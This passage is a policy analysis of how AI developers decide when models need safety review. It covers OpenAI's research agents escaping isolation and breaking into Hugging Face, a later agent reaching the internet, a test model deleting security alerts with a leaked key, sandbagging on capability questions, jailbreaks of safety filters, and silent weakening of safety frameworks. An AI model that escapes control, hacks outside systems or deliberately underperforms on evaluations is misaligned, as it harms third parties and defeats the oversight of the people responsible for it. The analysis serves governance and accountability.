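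California law may not have required OpenAI to report any of this. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but most of the incidents it lists involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute almost every part of that description. Zhang treats OpenAI's detailed August report as voluntary.

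### Was the research model "Critical"?

Within days, critics argued that OpenAI should have classified the unreleased model as Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out the threshold, which a model can reach in either of two ways:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help.
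- It can plan and carry out a new kind of cyberattack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

Under OpenAI's framework, if a model is labeled Critical, the company must halt its further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the July models qualified on a plain reading, since they had worked independently over a weekend, tried different approaches and combined several unknown flaws. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI read the framework the same way. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this incident didn't meet the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

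Johnson also saw room for doubt, because the flaws the models used may not have covered "all severity levels" and a stricter reader might want to see a model take over the core of an operating system. The critics' case has other gaps. Hugging Face is one company, while the first test requires success against many critical systems. The agents also shared discoveries and pooled their computing power, which OpenAI believes took them well beyond what any one agent could do. The framework describes what "the model" can do, and doesn't make clear whether that includes many copies working together.

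The critics have a stronger argument on the second test. Nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face or gave them a plan, and they got a long way in. Without more technical detail, outsiders can't settle the remaining questions of whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target and whether the strategy was new.

OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's question about whether the models were Critical. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report. On 28 July the company added that it would take its findings to its Safety Advisory Group and its board's safety committee under the framework. On 7 August it confirmed that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. Its incident summary, published later that month, describes IM1 at length but doesn't give it a level.

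OpenAI revealed only by implication that it had not classified IM1 as Critical. On 1 September, it gave that classification to Astra, an upcoming model, and called Astra the first model to receive it. OpenAI didn't publish its reasons for not classifying IM1 as Critical, but it may have judged IM1 less capable than Astra, which found and exploited new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system during expert testing. OpenAI had also deactivated and encrypted IM1 by 1 September, so classifying it would not have changed how staff handled it, but would have shown whether the company had been developing a Critical model without Critical safeguards.

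Astra got the label through a much more orderly process. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability and paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It then ran more tests and added safeguards it considered sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the public launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning.

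### Pauses and information requests

OpenAI paused parts of its research several times that summer and autumn. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training process rewards good results.

| When, in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|
| Straight after the incident | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet |
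| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the August pauses to the incident and the early results on Astra. The company now monitors all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If the monitoring system raises its most serious type of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they don't, they should pause the work.

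The September pause followed a smaller escape. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a research agent in training got limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. This was a large improvement on July, when agents had been at work for days, but stopping the run still took two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

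The company chose all of these pauses itself. Regulators' first public step was to request information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the European Commission had written to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory move under the AI Act. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), drawing on Euractiv's reporting, explains that the letters to more than 30 companies concerned copyright, while separate letters about safety went to a smaller group of leading developers, which the Commission didn't name.

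The safety letters included questions about how developers stop people or other AI systems from stealing their models, what access they give outside testers, and how they monitor use after public release. A developer's answers about security could well reveal something about unreleased models. But a request for information doesn't settle whether the Act's duties apply to those models, and a company could answer in full while maintaining that they don't.

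### A review before each move

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into three stages. Before a model moves to the next stage, it has to pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards.

| Stage | Who uses the model, and where | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train, test and use it in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
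| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, outside isolation | Training the model to behave as intended, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Members of the public and organisations | The same training and filters, plus investigations of suspicious use |

As 日本時事新聞 explains, OpenAI regards giving staff access to a model as a major change in risk. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI staff first test whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replay records of past coding work to see how it behaves. A rule triggered only by release would not require these checks until much later.

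This closes the gap for models headed for public release, but a review at each move would not have caught IM1, which was still in the research stage when it broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had no plan to move it anywhere. For a model like that, safety depends entirely on the isolation and monitoring that OpenAI now requires during research. OpenAI can also still decide whether an activity counts as research or as staff use. If 200 engineers use an isolated model to help write production code, they might call it an experiment, and that label would determine whether a review is due.

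In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for an earlier check, requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The requirement would have applied to IM1 during training. OpenAI described full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear engineers use, as an aspiration, and was still working on a framework for them.

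### When "research" is the label that triggers review

In American medicine, by contrast, a doctor who wants to avoid months of paperwork has a reason not to call a project research. Federal rules generally require an ethics board to review research on people, and define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A project meant only to improve a hospital's own care is "quality improvement" and needs no such review.

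In 2006, Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported that bloodstream infections fell by up to two-thirds in a project where about 100 intensive care units in Michigan used a short checklist when inserting catheters. Johns Hopkins University, where Pronovost worked, had decided that the project didn't need full ethics review. The federal regulator disagreed in 2007, after a complaint, because the team had studied the results systematically to learn from them. The hospitals then stopped collecting data. After a public outcry, the regulator announced in early 2008 that they could continue, since they were now just using the checklist and tracking infections.

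The checklist posed the same small risk to patients throughout, but the purpose of the people collecting the data changed. The AI exclusions also depend on purpose, except that a research purpose exempts a system from review instead of triggering it. By all accounts OpenAI's July tests really were research, so the harm to Hugging Face did not depend on anyone mislabeling them.

### The case for exempting research

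Researchers have good reasons to resist a review of every model they train. Most experiments are small, and many fail within days. Suppose a lab starts 300 training experiments a month and a full review takes 10 weeks of staff time. Reviewing them all would take 3,000 weeks of work a month, which would require about 700 full-time reviewers. Reviewing only the three largest each month would require about seven.

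Some safety research also depends on models that would fail any review. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained models to have hidden bad behaviour to test whether standard safety training would remove it. It often didn't. A rule that a model must behave well before anyone experiments on it would have prevented that study. Similarly, a developer that tests a model's hacking ability with its refusals switched on may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless.

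This is a good argument for removing safeguards from the model during a test, but a much weaker one for removing the monitoring around it. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. That is expensive for a large lab, but monitoring doesn't make researchers wait for permission.

Stricter conditions can also delay safety work. When OpenAI moved its research to more secure systems in August, many projects stopped until staff could transfer them, and the company gave priority to safety and alignment work. A university group without its own security engineers might not be able to meet the same conditions.

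Such a group would rarely need to. A student who fine-tunes a small model on a laptop is doing research, as OpenAI was with IM1, but the student's model couldn't break into a well-defended company however badly it behaved. Exempting both projects because they are research ignores this difference in capability, which matters most to anyone outside the lab.

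## Capability and compute thresholds

A student's small model and OpenAI's IM1 differ mainly in what they can do, so a good review trigger would measure ability. Lawmakers in the EU and California use training compute as a proxy for ability. AI developers test models for dangerous abilities and compare the results with the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. Capability is more closely related to the danger than compute is, but it is harder to verify, and measuring it leaves far more to the developer's judgement.

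### What the compute thresholds count

The EU AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ training operations, and California sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶. Both laws count cumulative compute. In California, the total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). A developer therefore can't stay under the threshold by splitting one long training effort into a base model and several later updates.

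The EU's figure only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A provider can argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the figure, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. California's figure is a fixed definition, but most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

An inspector with access to a company's records can check a model's training compute without testing the model. Suppose a developer ran 50,000 chips for 60 days, each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the chips averaged 40% of full speed. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the total is 50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5.2 million, or about 1.04×10²⁶ operations. Electricity bills and purchase records would make it hard to hide half the chips. The developer could still argue that the average speed was 35%, which would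 lower the total to about 9×10²⁵, below the threshold in California's definition. An adjustment of that size would not bring a company at three times the threshold below it.

A developer can also make this calculation before training starts. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law covers companies that have "initiated the training" of a frontier model, so a company can be covered before training is finished. Outsiders without the records have to estimate. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins could report only that analysts believed a few models, including some from OpenAI and xAI, had passed 10²⁶ operations.

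### Distillation and computation at run time

A developer can produce a capable model with little training compute by distilling it from a stronger one. The example below uses the rules of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text and generating text takes about two.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2×10²⁶ operations. The model then writes 1 trillion tokens of worked answers, using another 2×10²⁴ operations. The developer trains a smaller model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of these answers and ordinary text, which takes 6×10²⁴ operations.

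| What the total includes | Operations | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above California's 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model's training | 1.2×10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Small model's training | 6×10²⁴ | No | No |
| Small model's training and the worked answers | 8×10²⁴ | No | No |
| All of the above | 1.28×10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

The small model might come close to the large one on the tasks in the worked answers, with a twentieth of the training compute. If the large model's training compute were added to the small model's total, the small model would cross the threshold, but so would a tiny recipe chatbot distilled from the same large model. As a compromise, the version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

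Users can also get better results from a model by letting it work longer. US government testers found that GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was still making progress on hard hacking tasks after 50 million tokens and tens of hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). For a model with 1 trillion parameters, generating 50 million tokens would take about 10²⁰ operations, a millionth of California's threshold. Neither law's threshold would count those operations, because they happen after training, and the customer often decides how long the model runs.

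More efficient training also weakens the link between training compute and risk. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that DeepSeek's models in 2025 fell below 10²⁶ operations, although government tests had found them much easier to hijack than comparable American models. Compute still works as a first filter because it spares thousands of small developers from expensive tests, but falling just below the threshold is poor evidence that a particular model is safe.

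### From threat model to determination

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI follows roughly six steps to decide whether a model has "High" or "Critical" capability. The cybersecurity tests for GPT-5.3-Codex illustrate these steps.

1. **Threat model.** OpenAI works out how a model could cause severe harm. OpenAI tracks a category only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. For cybersecurity, staff studied past attacks and concluded that each had required finding advanced flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently.
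2. **Threshold.** A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do so by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws.
3. **Proxy tests.** Nobody can let a model attack a real power company to see what happens, so OpenAI uses a substitute for each skill. These are professional-level hacking puzzles, 34 challenges based on real flaws in web applications, and 15 attack scenarios on a simulated network.
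4. **Indicative score.** OpenAI sets a pass mark for each test in advance. Reaching it suggests that the model may have crossed the threshold.
5. **Expert judgement.** The Safety Advisory Group weighs the scores with other evidence, such as how reliable each test is.
6. **Determination.** The group concludes that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold.

In November 2025, OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not reach High in cybersecurity, but expected models to do so soon. That model passed 9 of the 15 network scenarios. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 and became the first model to reach the pass mark on all three tests.

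OpenAI had to make many choices to get these numbers. For instance, it gave a model 16 attempts at each network scenario and counted one success as a pass. Under that rule, a model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has an 81% chance of passing (1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81), compared with 10% if it had only one attempt. This choice leans towards caution, but OpenAI could have made a less cautious one without changing the wording of the threshold.

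Staff also had to decide which successes counted. In a scenario about evading security software, GPT-5.3-Codex set off alerts, found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts, and completed the task. OpenAI had left the key there by mistake, and the model failed once the scenario was repaired. The repair is fair if the aim is to test evasion as designed, but real networks contain mistakes like this and real attackers use them.

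The outside results were mixed. Irregular, a security company, found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved 72% of its challenges on finding and exploiting flaws, slightly fewer than the 75% GPT-5.2-Codex solved. The new model solved none of Irregular's longest, multi-stage scenarios. OpenAI regarded passing its three tests as necessary but not sufficient for a High classification. The Safety Advisory Group could probably have defended either classifying the model as High or deciding not to.

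Outside experts still depend on the developer for information. METR, a non-profit that measures how long AI agents can work on their own, based its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on what OpenAI told it about the model's training and expected abilities.

Even an exact numerical threshold leaves room for argument about which models it covers. In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule against deploying a model that lies more than 50% of the time on the MASK test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time, on the ground that the rule did not apply to a coding model. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article in the Midas Project's own publication, Gallagher objects that a coding agent may be more dangerous if it lies. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. One such score is weak evidence that xAI aimed for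 a score just under the limit, but it is what one would expect from the earlier arithmetic.

### How a weak test can hide a crossing

A model can have a dangerous ability and still score below the pass mark, most simply because it refuses to answer. On one biology test, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time. Suppose the pass mark is 80%, and a model could correctly answer 85% of the questions but refuses 30% of them at random. It would score only about 60%. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers when deciding on thresholds, which would raise the score to about 90%. A developer that marked refusals as wrong could report in good faith that the same model was safe.

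A model may also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call "sandbagging". Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions about its capabilities, and in some cases reasoned explicitly about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI should then find a better way to test the model or use a high estimate of its capabilities.

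Some tests are too short to show how a model will behave on long tasks. A one-hour test, for example, is unlikely to reveal what a model will do on its third day of trying to solve a problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks produced new kinds of failure during limited internal use. The company's pre-deployment tests had not caught these failures, and it paused access.

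OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, which is sensible but doesn't show how much more the model can do. If a model misses a pass mark by two points, the Safety Advisory Group has to guess whether a more patient tester would have gotten it to pass.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and "in conjunction with"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 as the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Within days, the Midas Project accused the company of leaving out some safeguards required by that label. The dispute was about one phrase in a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

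For each threshold, the table describes the risk in one column and lists safeguards in another. In the row for High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protections against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. According to the risk column, cyberattacks could grow in volume, and "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models able to get past technical controls could undermine OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those needed to complete a cyberattack, without human direction.

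In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" this wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only when a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, so it concluded that the framework did not require the safeguards.

OpenAI's reading has some logic, because the risk column explains what the safeguards are for, and a model that can't work alone for long is less likely to sabotage its developer. But the safeguards column contains no such condition, and OpenAI could easily have included one. A separate entry in the framework also proposes a misalignment report for any model that combines long-range autonomy with High capability in any category. On OpenAI's reading, the cyber row adds little to that entry, though this isn't conclusive because the framework lists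 the report only as a "potential response". Still, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post from April 2025, identified cybersecurity as the only category that triggers this kind of safeguard, ten months before anyone had a stake in the answer. The critics' reading fits the text better, although OpenAI's fits the reason given for the rule.

If the safeguards were mandatory, OpenAI had not met the requirement. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex for five months, but the software checked the model's work only afterwards. The company acknowledged that this could not prevent harm and would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

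Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy, and the company admitted that it had no robust test or threshold for this. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line tasks. The evidence in the system card is mixed. The model's failure on Irregular's longest scenarios supports OpenAI's position. But in the cybersecurity chapter, OpenAI described the network results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and government testers saw the model make progress for tens of hours.

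OpenAI handled the two uncertainties in opposite ways. It assumed High cyber capability because it couldn't rule it out, but assumed that long-range autonomy was absent because it hadn't seen enough evidence of it. It had layered protections against misuse ready for High cyber capability, while assuming long-range autonomy would have required safeguards it was still developing. This doesn't prove that the available safeguards determined the conclusion, but rule-writers should expect developers to be tempted to let them.

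Nolan (2026) reports the objections in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't show the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the documents and wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to Gallagher, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler took the same view.

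OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks. A spokesperson said that the model had completed the full testing process and had not shown long-range autonomy on proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this last finding.

### What California has done since

The California attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No regulator or court appears to have ruled publicly on GPT-5.3-Codex since then.

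The Hugging Face incident in July revived the argument. The Midas Project told Nolan that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy, so the safeguards should have applied even under OpenAI's interpretation. OpenAI could answer that the test was not a large-scale internal deployment.

California then opened a formal investigation into the incident and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Johnson's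 *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigations.

No court has yet tested these claims. The title page of the state's complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53. Unfair competition claims can rest on breaches of other laws, so a judge could still decide what it means for a developer to follow its own framework. But the complaint centres on the summer's incidents, and a judge could decide the case without considering the wording on autonomy.

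### The missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project also accused OpenAI of assessing its models under the wrong document. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote partly to satisfy SB 53, covers four kinds of risk and uses tiers from 1 to 3 to measure how far a model's abilities have progressed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had not published tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and had instead rated all three under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project counted this as at least three violations of the law.

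OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to severe risks, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices align with particular legal requirements. It also pointed to the safety findings in its system cards.

How much the public missed depends on the type of risk, because the two frameworks partly overlap.

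| Risk in the Frontier Governance Framework | Closest match in the Preparedness Framework | Can a reader work out the tier? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | High and Critical cybersecurity capability | Yes, since Tiers 2 and 3 use almost the same words |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | High and Critical biological and chemical capability | For biological and chemical threats |
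| Harmful manipulation | None | No, and the framework doesn't define separate tiers for it |
| Loss of control | AI self-improvement, which covers part of it | Only in part |

Because OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, readers can infer that it belongs in Tier 3, but they can't make the same inference about loss of control, the risk that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. That gap matters most, because the summer's incidents had drawn public attention to this risk.

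OpenAI's wording gives it some defence, because it describes using the tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those on self-improvement. OpenAI may also have assigned tiers internally without publishing them. That would answer the charge that it skipped the assessment, but not necessarily the charge that it failed to report it, since SB 53 separately requires a public summary. A missing tier is a minor fault if the system card discusses the same risk in detail. The breach would be much more serious if OpenAI never made the loss-of-control assessment, and outsiders can't tell which happened from the missing tier alone.

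### Treating a threshold as crossed

When tests are inconclusive, a developer can assume that a model has crossed a threshold and apply the safeguards anyway. OpenAI says it does this as a precaution when it is "unable to rule out" a crossing. It did so for biological and chemical risks with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, and later for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex. Public statements do not always distinguish an assumed crossing from a confirmed one. Fortune (2026) quotes Sam Altman calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", although OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence of this.

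Anthropic had taken the same approach two months before ChatGPT Agent. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft of the model and against misuse for weapons. It could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, as it had done for earlier models, though it had not established that the model had crossed it. Anthropic said it would keep testing and might relax the protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold.

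Under this practice, a developer that has already applied the safeguards might stop paying for more accurate tests, since the results may not change anything. But the alternative default gives developers an even worse incentive. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the safeguards for a model cost $20 million and a better test costs $2 million.

- If the developer must treat an uncertain case as crossed, the test could save it $20 million by clearing the model. The test is worth paying for whenever the chance of that is above 10%.
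- If the developer may treat an uncertain case as uncrossed, it is already avoiding the $20 million. A better test can only add to its costs, so a developer that cares only about money will never run it.

The worry is therefore justified mainly when a developer is already almost sure that a model is above the threshold. If the test has a 5% chance of showing that the model is below it, testing would save $1 million on average and cost $2 million. Skipping the test then does little harm to safety, because the safeguards are in place, but the public never learns how far above the threshold the model is.

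Money for testing whether a model is truly High may be better spent on checking that its safeguards work. OpenAI's testers searched GPT-5.3-Codex for 1,375 hours for universal jailbreaks, single methods that reliably defeat one of the model's main filters, and found six. The UK AI Security Institute developed one in about 10 hours. OpenAI decided it could launch without delay because it had other layers of protection and would fix the flaws. A precautionary label reduces risk only through the safeguards that come with it, and more capability tests would not have exposed these weaknesses.

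Caution also becomes more disruptive at higher thresholds. High capability requires safeguards that a large company can often prepare in advance, while Critical capability can stop development. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, recalled that its strict consequences created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher, who quotes this, notes that Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. OpenAI's caution over Astra delayed the model by less than four weeks, so it is evidence only that a developer will accept a short delay.

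## Changing the trigger itself

In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI argued about what its rule meant but did not change the wording. A developer that writes its own safety framework can also rewrite the rule. Suppose a framework requires a full assessment of any model that scores at least 60% on a hacking test, and the developer expects its next model to score 65%. The developer could try to avoid the assessment by calling the model an update or an experiment. It could also raise the threshold to 70%, and then a score of 65% would not require an assessment, whatever the developer called the model.

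Outsiders can easily miss such a change, because they usually compare a new model with the current framework, not last year's. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports nine cases in which a developer replaced its framework with an altered file under the same version label. Most of the edits were trivial, such as a corrected spelling. But by late March 2025, Meta had removed the words "match or" from its statement of which models the framework covers. The framework then no longer covered models that only equalled the most capable existing ones.

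### How Zhu measured silent changes

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the safety frameworks of the twelve developers that have published one, along with anything each developer wrote about its revisions. Seven had issued more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, defined as statements that bind a developer to a practice, however loosely. Zhu calls a change to a commitment "material" if it alters what the commitment covers, the threshold or trigger, who acts, how firmly the developer is bound, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result.

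For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. There were three possible answers:

- Announced. Meta's changelog stated that its measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- Partially announced. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and changed this to at least every twelve. Its changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" but not that the interval had doubled.
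- Silent. OpenAI dropped a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access", and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this.

| How the developer's account treated the change | Material changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 140 | 36% |
| Partially announced | 134 | 34% |
| Silent | 118 | 30% |

Under Zhu's strict standard, a partial announcement counts as silence, which gives a rate of 64%. Under the lenient standard, only the last row counts, and the rate falls to 30%. Both rates exclude xAI, which revised its framework four times without publishing any account of the changes.

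The rates also depend on whether Zhu counts individual commitments or whole sections. A changelog may mention a section without covering every commitment in it, so the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20% when Zhu counted whole sections.

### Weakened commitments

Developers made 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs. In 230 of these, or 75%, they weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu counted commitments that were partly strengthened and partly weakened as weakened, but leaving those out only lowers the share to 70%.

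The 75% figure excludes 173 commitments that developers added, so it isn't the share of all revisions that weakened the frameworks. If every addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up 230 of 479 changes, or 48%, but that would be too generous because some additions replaced something stronger. The count also gives every change the same weight, so dropping a promise to pause development counts the same as lengthening the interval between meetings.

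Developers were less open about weakenings than strengthenings. Under the strict standard, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings counted as silent. Under the lenient standard, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers therefore mentioned the general subject about as often in both cases, but were less likely to make the direction of the change clear when it was a weakening. The gap under the strict standard appeared in seven of the eight pairs with an account, although four of those seven had four or fewer strengthenings each.

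### How reliable the figures are

The most serious limitation is that no human coded the changes independently of the author, Zhu, who also wrote the coding rules and had a hypothesis to test. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped with the first pass, Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, and further Claude models repeated parts of the work as a check. Agreement among the models shows that they can apply the rules consistently, but not that the rules or the judgements are right. Independent human coders would also help because 165 of the 392 changes used to calculate the silence rates come from Anthropic's own revisions.

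Agreement was close on which changes were material but much weaker on what counts as announced. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, two models that Zhu used as second coders scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's codes, below the 0.667 that researchers usually want even for tentative conclusions. When Zhu rechecked the disputed cases, the lenient rate dropped from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate moved only from 67% to 64%. On a sample of 50 commitments, the second coders put the strict rate at 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%.

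Nobody has produced a similar figure for other industries' safety rules, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high.

### Triggers before and after

Zhu's category for triggers and thresholds contains 69 material changes, 60 of which came with some account. Of those, 60% were silent under the strict standard but only 18% under the lenient one, the lowest lenient rate of any category. Developers usually mentioned that they had revised their triggers, but often didn't say how.

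| Developer and new version | Earlier trigger or threshold | Later version | Developer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Capability levels "sharpened" |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Full assessment at "4x or more in Effective Compute", or after six months of fine-tuning and similar gains | A Risk Report every three to six months | Announced the reports, but not the loss of the compute trigger |
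| xAI, June 2026 | A model must lie in "less than 1 out of 2" cases on the MASK test | General "risk acceptance criteria", with no number | None |
| Naver, July 2026 | Quarterly evaluation, or sooner if performance rises sixfold | Assessment before launch and evaluation afterwards | Announced that several criteria would replace the performance-based one |

xAI's old limit was the one that Grok 4.1 Thinking had met with a score of 49%. The new criteria give outsiders no figure to compare a score with.

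DeepMind's threshold applies to models that speed up AI research. Zhu highlights the removal of "2x", but whether this weakened the rule is debatable, because the figure was only an example. Zhu's own coding rules treat changes to examples as immaterial unless they alter the rule itself. Another edit to the same sentence seems more important. The phrase "can or has been used" to accelerate research became "has been used", so a model with the ability might not count until someone uses it for this.

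DeepMind also removed the fixed baseline of 2020–2024. Suppose AI progress had already become 50% faster by 2026, and a new model then raised it to twice the 2020–2024 pace. That would be only a third faster than the 2026 pace, and "historical rates" could refer to either period.

In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) described the new version as expanding the risks covered and refining how DeepMind assesses them. A threshold also became vaguer, which readers would be unlikely to guess from this description. DeepMind may have had a good reason, since such a threshold is hard to define precisely. Anthropic has revised its equivalent twice since February 2026 and acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

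DeepMind's next revision, in April 2026, was its only one without a press release, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. But the document included a list of changes, and its strict silence rate was 48%, compared with 75% for the previous version. The list made eight of the ten strengthenings clear, but none of the six weakenings.

### Anthropic's reasons for Risk Reports

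Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's public models, and internal ones that could pose significantly greater risks. It describes the models' capabilities and safeguards, estimates the overall risk, and explains whether the benefits justify it.

Anthropic gave three main reasons for rewriting the policy:

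- Capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.
- Governments had acted slowly on AI safety and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
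- One company probably could not provide some of the safeguards intended for more capable models. The research institute RAND had described the highest of its security standards as "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It turned its most demanding requirements into recommendations for the whole industry and dropped its commitment to pause. GovAI at first reacted negatively, but concluded that admitting these constraints was better than maintaining commitments the company would not follow.

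These reasons help explain why Anthropic changed what happens after a model crosses a threshold, but not why it stopped using compute to decide when a model needs a full assessment. The announcement doesn't mention the second change. GovAI noticed that the policy also dropped radiological and nuclear risks without explanation.

### Is a schedule weaker than a change-based trigger?

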